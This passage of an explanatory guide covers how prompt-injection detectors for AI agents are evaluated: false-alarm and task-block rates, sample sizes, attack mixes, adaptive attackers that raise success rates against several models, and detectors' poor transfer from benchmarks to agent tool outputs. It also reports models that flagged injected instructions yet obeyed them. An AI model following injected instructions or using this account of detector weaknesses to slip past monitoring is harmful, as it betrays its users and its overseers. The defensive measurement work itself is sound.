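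That explanation fits some cases, but it can't account for most of the 69%. ProtectAI v2 also read the documents without the questions, and it flagged only 7% of the safe ones while catching 89% of the attacks. Hiding the question from Rai's own detector, which normally reads both, raised the share of safe records it flagged from 2.6% to just 3.8%. A rate as high as 69% more likely comes from Prompt-Guard-86M's training, its threshold or the choice of which label counted as a flag.

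The user's question may matter more in ambiguous cases. Rai also built 120 pairs of records in which the same sentence is legitimate in one document and an attack in another. His detector labelled both records correctly in 75% of pairs, ProtectAI v2 in 54% and Prompt-Guard-86M in 9%. ProtectAI v2's score suggests that the rest of the document is often enough to tell the two apart. Rai's detector also had the advantage of training on data from the same generator, though not on the pairs themselves.

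### How certain are the labels?

Some test items are benign because a person or a model wrote them to contain no attack. Others come from real traffic and are assumed to be benign because attacks are rare there. Real traffic is more representative, but it may contain attacks that nobody has noticed.

When a detector correctly flags one of those hidden attacks, the tester counts a false alarm. If *c* is the share of supposedly benign items that carry an attack, then:

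measured FPR = (1 − *c*) × true FPR + *c* × TPR

In the worked example, 10 of 100,000 outputs carry an injection, so *c* is 0.01% if the company treats all its traffic as benign. With a TPR of 80% and a true FPR of 1%, the measured FPR is 1.008%, so the error hardly matters. If the true FPR were 0.01% with the same TPR, the measured FPR would be about 0.018%, nearly twice the true value. If the tester then raised the threshold to bring the measured rate down to 0.01%, the detector would miss more attacks than necessary.

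To fix this, people can read the flagged items and relabel any real attacks. Correcting the FPR doesn't require finding the attacks that the detector missed, because those add nothing to the false-alarm count and barely change the total. Reviewers should see the user's request alongside each item, since the correct label can depend on it. Mixing in some unflagged items would stop reviewers from assuming that every item is suspicious.

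Cleaning the data can cause the opposite error. Jacob and colleagues took real chats from the public LMSYS collection and removed every chat that a moderation model scored above 1% for toxicity, to keep jailbreaks out of the benign set. But a provider's detector would have to process rude and harmful chats too, and those without an injection are still benign. If detectors flag such chats more often than polite ones, the filtered set understates the FPR. In the extreme case, a tester who removed everything the detector itself flagged would measure an FPR of zero.

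Synthetic data can lose its difficult cases in a similar way. Rai removed 81 of 740 records (11%) from the test split because the two models disagreed about their labels, compared with 4% from the training split. The test split contained all the paired records, and removing these records broke up about half of the pairs. The main test therefore measures FPRs only on documents that both models labelled the same way.

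### From flagged outputs to interrupted tasks

Users experience false alarms as tasks that stop or go wrong, and a task can involve many outputs. The task block rate is the share of harmless tasks in which the detector flags at least one item. If each of a task's *k* outputs has the same chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − FPR)^*k*. So:

task block rate = 1 − (1 − FPR)^*k*

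| FPR per output | 5 outputs per task | 20 outputs per task | 100 outputs per task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Each task in the worked example has 20 outputs. An FPR of 1% would interrupt about 18% of tasks, or roughly 900 of the 5,000 a day, and an FPR of 0.1% would interrupt about 2%, or 100 a day. To keep the task block rate at 1%, the company would need an FPR of about 0.05%. The task block rate is an upper limit on the share of harmless tasks that fail because of the detector, since a task may still succeed if the system discards one output and continues instead of abandoning the task.

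The independence assumption is rarely accurate. If the format of one tool's outputs triggers false alarms, the detector will flag that tool repeatedly, often within the same task. The company's 1,000 or so daily false alarms could affect as many as 1,000 tasks if each fell in a different one, or as few as 50 if the detector flagged all 20 outputs in each affected task. In general, when all tasks have *k* outputs, the task block rate lies between the FPR and *k* times the FPR, here between 1% and 20%. Independence gives 18%, which is near the top of that range, so clustering usually interrupts fewer tasks than the formula gives.

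Clustered false alarms can be much worse for the users they affect. In the earlier mix, the detector flags 8% of documentation and 0.2% of everything else. Suppose that a tenth of tasks read only documentation and the rest read none. Even if false alarms are independent within each task, the detector will interrupt 81% of the documentation tasks and 4% of the others. The overall task block rate is about 12%, below the 18% from the simple formula, but the assistant is almost useless for anyone who works with manuals. Retrying may not help, because a detector that gives the same text the same score will flag the same page each time.

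A company can avoid the assumption by running whole tasks and measuring the share of them with at least one flag. It should report this rate by type of task, along with the number of outputs per task, since long tasks offer more chances for a false alarm.

### How many benign items does a low FPR need?

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR well above zero if the test was small. If the true FPR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent benign items is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the FPR after a test with no false alarms is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that the FPR is below 0.1% at this confidence level takes about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms.

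With a few alarms, the same claim needs a larger test.

| False alarms in the test | Items needed to claim "below 1%" | Items needed to claim "below 0.1%" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good detector can easily fail a test that is barely large enough. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without an alarm. A tester who expects a rate close to the target should plan a much larger test.

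In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without generating text. He reports that the models with at least 4 billion parameters caught up to 95.2% of attacks with 0.0% false alarms on a small benign set of 125 questions. Of these, 75 were ordinary and 50 were harmless questions about subjects such as security and programming, with words like "password" and "override" in them.

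With no false alarms in 125 items, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the FPR is 0% to 2.9%. The 3/*n* rule gives a lower limit of 2.4% because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side instead of 2.5% on each side. For the 50 difficult questions, the two-sided interval extends to 7.1%. An FPR of 2.9% would mean about 2,900 false alarms a day in the worked example and, if they were independent, interruptions in about 45% of tasks. Delaunay's result is good evidence that, unlike some earlier detectors, these models don't flag most questions containing suspicious words, but it can't show that their FPR is below 1%.

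By the same calculation, a detector that flags none of NotInject's 339 sentences still has an upper bound of about 0.9% on its FPR for sentences of that kind. Each subset has only 113 sentences, so one false alarm changes its FPR by nearly a percentage point. Small samples matter less when the rate is high. Prompt-Guard-86M flagged 69% of Rai's 342 safe records, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 74%, so a larger sample of similar documents would still show a high FPR.

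All these intervals assume that the test items are independent random draws from the material of interest. Three thousand confirmations from one tool, identical except for a date, provide little more information than one. A company could instead sample whole tasks at random, and would then need no assumption about how alarms cluster within a task. To show that its task block rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 harmless tasks with no alarms. At 20 outputs per task, that is 6,000 outputs, the same number it would need to show that the FPR per output is below 0.05%.

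## What belongs in the attack test set?

A detector's TPR depends on the attacks in the test, just as its FPR depends on the harmless items. Some kinds of attack are much easier to detect than others, so the mix can change the overall TPR a great deal. The table below uses invented figures for two detectors, three kinds of attack and two test sets of 1,000 attacks each.

| | TPR of detector X | TPR of detector Y | Items in set A | Items in set B |
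|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks typed by the user | 95% | 60% | 500 | 0 |
| Injections that set an unrelated task | 80% | 70% | 400 | 300 |
| Injections that ask for an action close to the user's task | 40% | 65% | 100 | 700 |
| **Average on set A** | 83.5% | 64.5% | | |
| **Average on set B** | 52.0% | 66.5% | | |

Detector X wins by 19 percentage points on set A but loses by 14.5 on set B. If the ten daily injections in the worked example resembled set B, X would catch about five of them, rather than the eight expected from its average on set A. As with the FPR, testers should report a separate figure for each class of attack, so that a company can weight the figures by the attacks it expects.

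### Choosing the classes

The first choice is between direct injection, which comes from the user, and indirect injection, which comes from outside material. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's safety tests, gives separate results for the two. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time and indirect attacks 3.77% of the time. These rates measure the model's own resistance, not a detector's performance, but they show how far apart the two classes can be. An equal mix would average 1.9%, which misrepresents both. For a detector that screens tool outputs, the indirect attacks are the relevant ones, and jailbreaks belong in a separate test.

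The attacker's goal matters too. An attacker may want the agent to take an action, such as forwarding a file, or to give the user a different answer, such as a recommendation for a particular shop. Other injections set an unrelated task. Jacob and colleagues explain their attack templates with examples in which the injected text is an instruction for a summarising program to print a fixed word. That request is unrelated to the surrounding document, so it is probably easier to spot than a request to forward a file in an email about files. An attack that changes the answer may involve no tool call, so a check that examines only tool calls would miss it.

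*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the injections in 38,675 web pages by goal, position, language and type of attack. About 43% of the injections ask for an unauthorised action, 34% try to disrupt the user's task and 18% try to extract data. Only 3% aim to spread false information, so an average over the whole set would be a poor measure of how well a detector protects the agent's answers.

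About 89% of the injections contain English. In 24% of cases the injection and its page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to treat the change of language as a warning sign, and would then do worse against attacks written in the page's language.

A detector that accepts only a limited amount of text will miss any attack beyond that limit, however obvious, unless it reads long documents in pieces. The *BrowseSafe++* test split contains 9,175 attacks, but only ten are near the end of a long document. One extra miss would lower the TPR for that class by ten percentage points, so testers who care about long documents need to add more attacks there.

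The format of the page also affects which attacks a detector finds. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages as HTML and as Markdown, a simpler text format, and checked that the injections survived the conversion. Recall was about 4 points lower on Markdown for attacks that openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, but 14 to 16 points lower for three other classes, including attacks that assign the agent a new role. A company should therefore test detectors on pages in the format its agent reads.

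Even a carefully chosen mix of attacks goes out of date. Attacks that assign a new role rose from 21% of the distinct injections collected in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. A shift of that size could change a detector's average TPR even if the detector stayed the same.

### Where the attacks come from, and whether they work

Testers can build attacks from templates or collect them from real traffic. Templates take little effort and let testers know for certain which inputs are attacks, but they limit the variety. Jacob and colleagues used published templates and some attacks written by people. They left out attacks produced by automated optimisation because those took a lot of computation to generate.

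Collected attacks are more realistic, but someone has to find them first. Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* come from pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. A page became a candidate if an existing classifier flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then each voted twice on whether the page contained an injection, and the page stayed in the set only if at least four of the six votes were yes. An injection that both the classifier and the patterns missed could not enter the set, so the published TPRs probably overstate the share of real injections that the detectors would catch. GPT-5.5 was both a voting model and one of the tested detectors, which gives it an advantage.

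Many of the collected attacks don't work. Chen and colleagues ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks with the original injections, which achieved the attacker's goal in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. A sample may fail because its wording is unconvincing or because the agent has no tool for the requested action. The judging instructions for one of their experiments classify a goal as "not applicable" if the environment doesn't support it. Counting such a goal as a failed attack would make the agent look more resistant than it is.

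It is debatable whether a detector should be penalized for missing an attack that would never have worked. A company can still learn from a flag on a weak attempt that somebody is attacking it, and text that fails against one model may succeed against another. But if most attacks in the test set would fail in practice, a detector can score well while missing the few that would work. A sensible compromise is to keep all the samples and also report the TPR on those that succeeded against at least one undefended agent, naming the agents. The full set is still needed because an attacker can reword a failed injection and try again.

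### A missed attack, an obedient agent and actual harm

An injection hurts someone only if it gets past the detector, the agent obeys it, and the agent's action does damage. Papers often merge these three steps, but the TPR measures only how often the detector catches injections.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks in which the attacker's goal is met. Some authors count each attempt separately, while others count each test case once, however many attempts it took. For a system with a detector:

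ASR = (miss rate × share of missed attacks that succeed) + (TPR × share of flagged attacks that succeed anyway)

The ASR equals 1 minus the TPR if every missed attack succeeds and no flagged attack does. In the worked example, the TPR is 80%, so the detector misses 20% of attacks. If only one in five of those missed attacks succeeds, and no flagged attack does, the ASR is 4%.

Multiplying the miss rate by the ASR of the undefended agent can give a badly wrong estimate of the ASR with the detector. Chen and colleagues placed their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, and without it 4.0% of those injections succeeded. Multiplying the 5.5% miss rate by 4.0% gives 0.2%, or about two of the 1,024 tasks. The measured ASR with the detector was 1.4%, or about 14 tasks. The attacks that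 the detector missed may have been more likely to work than the ones it caught. If the attacker's goal was to stop the user's task, blocking the page can also make the attack succeed. With counts this small, some of the difference may be due to chance.

A model can also recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate run, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page as an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. A model's high TPR as a judge is therefore poor evidence that it would resist injections as an agent.

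The generous definition of "followed" included any movement towards the injected instruction, even an attempted tool call that never ran. In the separate test on 1,024 tasks, where success meant meeting a goal fixed in advance, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2% of the time. The tasks and tools weren't identical, but the stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. An ASR is hard to interpret without a definition of success.

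A successful attack in a test doesn't necessarily cause much harm. An attacker who makes an agent forward an old price list has succeeded, but has done the victim little harm. OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, and TechRepublic warns against reading them as the probability of a breach in a real product. An attack can also succeed even when the user gets what they asked for. In the runs with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks changed files, messages or other data, and in 182 of those the agent also completed the user's task.

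### When the detector gives no answer

Detectors built on large language models sometimes refuse to answer, fail to respond or return output that the testing software can't read. The tester has to decide how to count those items. Chen and colleagues retried failed and malformed answers up to three times but did not retry refusals. They excluded any answers that were still missing when they calculated their main scores.

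This choice made a large difference for Claude Fable 5.1, which refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. The paper reports scores with refusals left out and with refusals counted as flags. The table adds a third option, in which a refusal lets the page through. The TPRs and all the figures in the last row are calculated from the published rates.

| Treatment of refusals | TPR | FPR | F1 |
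|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left out | 90.1% | 6.5% | 0.90 |
| Counted as flags | 94.3% | 23.6% | 0.87 |
| Counted as passes | 52.3% | 5.3% | 0.66 |

How to score a refusal depends on what the product does when the detector gives no answer. If the product blocks the page, a refusal counts as a flag, so a refusal on a clean page is a false alarm. If it lets the page through, a refusal on an attacked page is a miss. The first row describes a system that couldn't exist, because a product has to do something with every page. If the product passes refused pages to another detector, the tester should score the two detectors together.

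Leaving items out can also make the test easier without anyone noticing. Jev 1.13, another model in the comparison, gave no answer for about 12% of HTML pages because they exceeded its length limit, so its HTML score doesn't cover the longest pages. Testers should report how many answers are missing for attacks and for benign items separately, with the reason for each.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed attack uses the same text whatever the defence does, while an adaptive attacker changes the text in response to the defence and tries again. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that defences which had done well against fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive attackers.

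Chen and colleagues tested fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker started with the original injection and had up to 64 attempts, with feedback after each failure. Its success rate rose from 2.1% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.5% to 65% against GPT-5.5 and from 0.6% to 95% against Kimi K2. The fixed attacks also gave a misleading ranking, since GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 until the attacker adapted.

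The size of the increase depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, adapted attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the attacker wanted to influence the answer, but only 8% of those where the attacker wanted to change files, messages or other data. Against Kimi K2, both rates were above 90%.

The detector BrowseSafe-Guard helped less than its TPR suggested. It had blocked 94.5% of the original injection pages, but once the attacker could adapt, attacks that got past it succeeded on 83% of tasks. It did slow the attacker down. After eight attempts, the ASR was 60% with the detector and 79% without it. The detector also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

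A TPR on fixed attacks is best read as an upper bound on the TPR against attackers who adapt. They can keep any text that already gets through and revise the rest, so adapting can't lower their success rate. The bound doesn't apply to careless attackers, whose injections may be easier to catch than those in the test set.

Adaptive results also have limits. The automated attacker was given the agent's response to each attempt, which a stranger who plants text on a website might never see. A weak automated attacker, on the other hand, would make a defence look stronger than it is. Reports of adaptive tests should state what the attacker could observe, how many attempts it had and whether the detector was running while it adapted.

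### One attempt or many

An attacker who can send one email can usually send more, so some developers report the share of test scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the formula for the task block rate would apply here too, with attempts in place of tool outputs:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

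Real attempts rarely meet those conditions. Suppose that 20% of single attempts succeed. If the attacker has a 20% chance on every attempt in every scenario, at least one attack will succeed in 89% of scenarios within ten attempts. If attacks always succeed in one scenario in five and never in the rest, the figure will still be 20%. The formula's estimate is therefore too high when scenarios differ in difficulty. It can be far too low if the attacker learns from each failure.

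Published results show errors in both directions.

- The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.
- VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card of February 2026; they are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without additional safeguards.
- The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a chart in Opus 5's system card, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses.
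- The Gemini result is from the adaptive test in *BrowseSafe++*, without the detector.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
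| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 8 | 28% | 78.9% |

The rows come from several tests, so they don't measure progress from one model to the next. Only the rows for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 use the same benchmark and conditions. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

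The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but in the graphical interface the attacker's success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, so a browser result should not be treated as a general one.

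Opus 5's figures date from July 2026, and Anthropic has released newer models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks in graphical interfaces, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Buyers should check the card for the exact model they plan to use.

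The expected number of successful attacks is easier to calculate than the chance of at least one, because the calculation doesn't assume that attempts are independent. If the company in the worked example had no detector and its ten daily injections succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, it could expect about seven successful attacks a year. They could be spread over the year or all come in one week, after an attacker found a wording that worked.

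## Do benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves in an agent?

Companies often choose a detector by its scores on public benchmarks. Liu's October 2026 study found that detection rates on those benchmarks mostly did not carry over to the tool outputs that an agent reads. At an FPR of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one well-known benchmark and 2.1% of those in a simulated agent. The company in the worked example would expect to catch nine or ten of its ten daily injections based on the benchmark rate, but at the simulated agent's rate it would catch about one every five days.

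### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu compared fifteen detectors and two general-purpose models acting as judges. To get tool outputs with reliable labels, he used AgentDojo, the simulated environment behind the earlier password example, which includes a correct sequence of tool calls for every user task. He ran those calls without a language model, which produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. All of them are benign because the environment contained no attacks.

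To get injected outputs, Liu placed an attack at every point that an outsider could write to and ran the same calls again. He counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run, and otherwise as benign. He had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo rearranges the line breaks in long text, so the search labelled every output with one common attack as benign. If he hadn't noticed, correct flags on those outputs would have counted as false alarms.

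The second simulated agent, τ-bench, handles customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 benign outputs. τ-bench includes no attacks, so Liu took instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which an outside seller might write. This produced 584 injected outputs.

Developers often report results on the third test set, BIPIA. It consists of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted, and Liu used 1,200 benign and 2,435 injected items from it.

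### Detection rates on the three benchmarks

The table shows the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1% for seven of the detectors and both judges.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
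| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

Benchmark scores don't reliably predict how a detector behaves in an agent. PIGuard leads on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth of the fifteen detectors on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs leads on both agents but misses more than 60% of the attacks in BIPIA. A good result on one agent doesn't guarantee a good result on another either, since Prismor and Sheltron each do well on only one of the two.

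To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's rank correlation. Take any two detectors. If the same one does better on both benchmarks, the pair agrees, and if they swap places, it disagrees. PIGuard and Prismor disagree, since PIGuard wins on BIPIA and Prismor wins on AgentDojo. Leaving ties aside:

rank correlation = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and near 0 for unrelated rankings. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so the two rankings put about half of the pairs in the same order. The correlation is 0.28 between the two agents and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, which put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order.

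With only fifteen detectors, unrelated rankings can produce a correlation of nearly 0.4 by chance, so none of these values is statistically significant. In these results, a detector's rank on one benchmark is a weak guide to its rank on another, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

The AgentDojo detection rates are less precise than the test's 585 benign items suggest, because those items are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template. At an FPR of 1%, a detector can raise false alarms on only one or two distinct outputs, so a single unusual output can change the threshold substantially. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate is 27% to 75%. PIGuard's is 0% to 4.4%, so its detection rate on AgentDojo is clearly low.

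The attacks also differ between the benchmarks. Every injection in AgentDojo tries to trigger an action, while BIPIA also includes attacks that change the answer or set an unrelated, harmless task. No detector or judge except PIGuard caught more than 39% of the unrelated tasks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the attacks in one group of code injections but 1% of those that change how the assistant answers. Liu asked the judges about unrequested actions and tasks and didn't try another wording, so a different question might have given better results.

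### False alarms per output and per task

Detectors' false-positive rates were more consistent than their detection rates. At the default threshold, the rank correlation between false-positive rates in AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of detectors ranked in the same order on both. Some detectors' rates still changed a lot. Prismor flagged 6.5% of benign outputs in AgentDojo and 46.2% in τ-bench.

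A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose poorly predicted its false-alarm rate on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

Liu also measured task block rates. We can compare them with the formula for independent false alarms, using AgentDojo's average of about 3.5 outputs per task.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked (formula) | Tasks blocked (measured) |
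|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The formula overestimates most of these block rates, partly because tasks vary in length. Suppose half of the tasks had one output and half had six, again averaging 3.5. A detector with a 30% FPR would block 30% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, or 59% overall. The formula gives 71% for 3.5 outputs.

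Length can't explain the differences between detectors, because they all screened the same tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 102 outputs in 67 tasks, PIGuard flagged 100 in 58, and Prompt Guard 1 (called PromptGuard in earlier sections) flagged 108 in 52. Prompt Guard 1 raised the most false alarms but blocked the fewest tasks, because more of its alarms fell in the same tasks. With only 97 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance.

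Most of AgentDojo's tasks are much shorter than the company's, which have 20 outputs each. Prompt Guard 2, with an FPR of 0.6%, blocked only 2.1% of AgentDojo's tasks, but it would block about 11% of the company's if false alarms were independent. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo, though 339 outputs are too few to show that its FPR is below about 0.9%. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of outputs and blocked 1.6% of tasks.

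### How formatting changes the scores

Many of the false alarms come from the way a tool formats its data. AgentDojo returns records in YAML, a text format that puts a label such as "message" before each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's default FPR on the benign outputs in the detection test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its TPR barely changed. Removing the markup from software documentation lowered PIGuard's FPR on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

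Sheltron takes a tag for the source of a text. When Liu tagged τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of using the general tag "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A company that used the wrong tag could conclude that the detector was useless.

These changes helped detection much less at a low FPR. Without the labels, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at an FPR of 1%. The more specific tag lowered Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%, although it greatly reduced false alarms at the default threshold. Anyone who changes the format should therefore measure both error rates again at the threshold they plan to use.

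### Overlap between training and test data

A detector may do well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on similar material. To check this, Liu searched for exact copies of benchmark text in the training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors whose developers had published enough of that data.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data but none from the test half. His main results use only the test half, so PIGuard wasn't trained on those exact attacks, but it was trained on attacks written by the same people and inserted into the same kinds of document. Including the training half in the evaluation raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%, which suggests that training on similar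 inputs helped much more than memorising particular attacks.

The InjecAgent attacks provide a more direct test. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts and never inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage when the attack appeared in a tool output, though a comparison with only nine unfamiliar attacks could miss a small advantage.

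Horizon-Labs led on both agents, even though Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in five public datasets that the detector's developers had used. All five datasets contain injections planted in documents or tool responses.

Liu concludes that a detector works best on inputs whose form resembles its training data, whether or not it has seen the attacks before. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because PIGuard and Horizon-Labs also differ in size, age and the amount of text they can read. The other detectors' results fit it only partly. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet the larger version caught more than half of the injections on both agents. A search for exact copies of the attacks in training data also misses paraphrases.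 A stronger test would train two copies of the same model on the same attacks, placed in short prompts for one copy and in tool outputs for the other.

The study has other limits. Both agents are simulations whose tools return tidy records, while real tools return web pages, error messages and long documents. The attacks are fixed rather than adaptive, and Liu tested no commercial services. He is the only author, and he directed Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. He published the code, so others can check the results.

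### Testing on a dataset that the detector has never seen

Liu tested detectors that were already trained, and could inspect the training data of only two. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a paper from a workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Fomin (2026) trained new detectors and so controlled their training data. These detectors are probes of a language model's internal values. The paper uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include jailbreaks, harmful requests and attempts to extract passwords as well as injections.

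In ordinary cross-validation, a tester mixes all the datasets, divides the mixture into five parts, and tests the detector on each part after training it on the other four. Every test item then comes from a dataset that also supplied training items. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains the detector on all the datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds.

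A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The change in accuracy varied much more between datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy with training items from the dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
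| Enron | Benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Enron contains no attacks, so its gap is a rise in FPR, from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that relied on the 0.8% figure would see a similar jump if it connected its detector to a mailbox unlike any in the training data.

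One likely reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign items, so identifying one of these datasets also reveals the label. Another classifier, given the same internal values, correctly identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. But the gap still averaged 12.5 percentage points in five datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts, so single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation. Fomin also tested a related detector without 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets. Its AUROC changed by only 0.001, and Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers transfer better did not close the gap.

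Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how the test combines scores. Each round produces a different classifier, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from another. That would matter to a tester comparing scores across rounds, but less to a company that runs one classifier and tunes its threshold.

The results also depended on the underlying language model. Among probes trained without InjecAgent, the one on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and the one on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A probe's result on one model is therefore weak evidence of how the same design will perform on another.

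Fomin also tested existing products. Prompt Guard 2, LlamaGuard and a Llama model acting as judge caught only 7–37% of indirect attacks, according to the abstract for *When Benchmarks Lie* on the ICLR website. The judge's low score depended heavily on its instructions. In a later comparison of four prompts, the same model's detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11%, at an FPR of 1.4%, to 93%, at an FPR of 18.9%. Because results vary this much between prompts, Liu's use of a single judge prompt is a real limitation.

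### Changing the kind of attack and the harmless text

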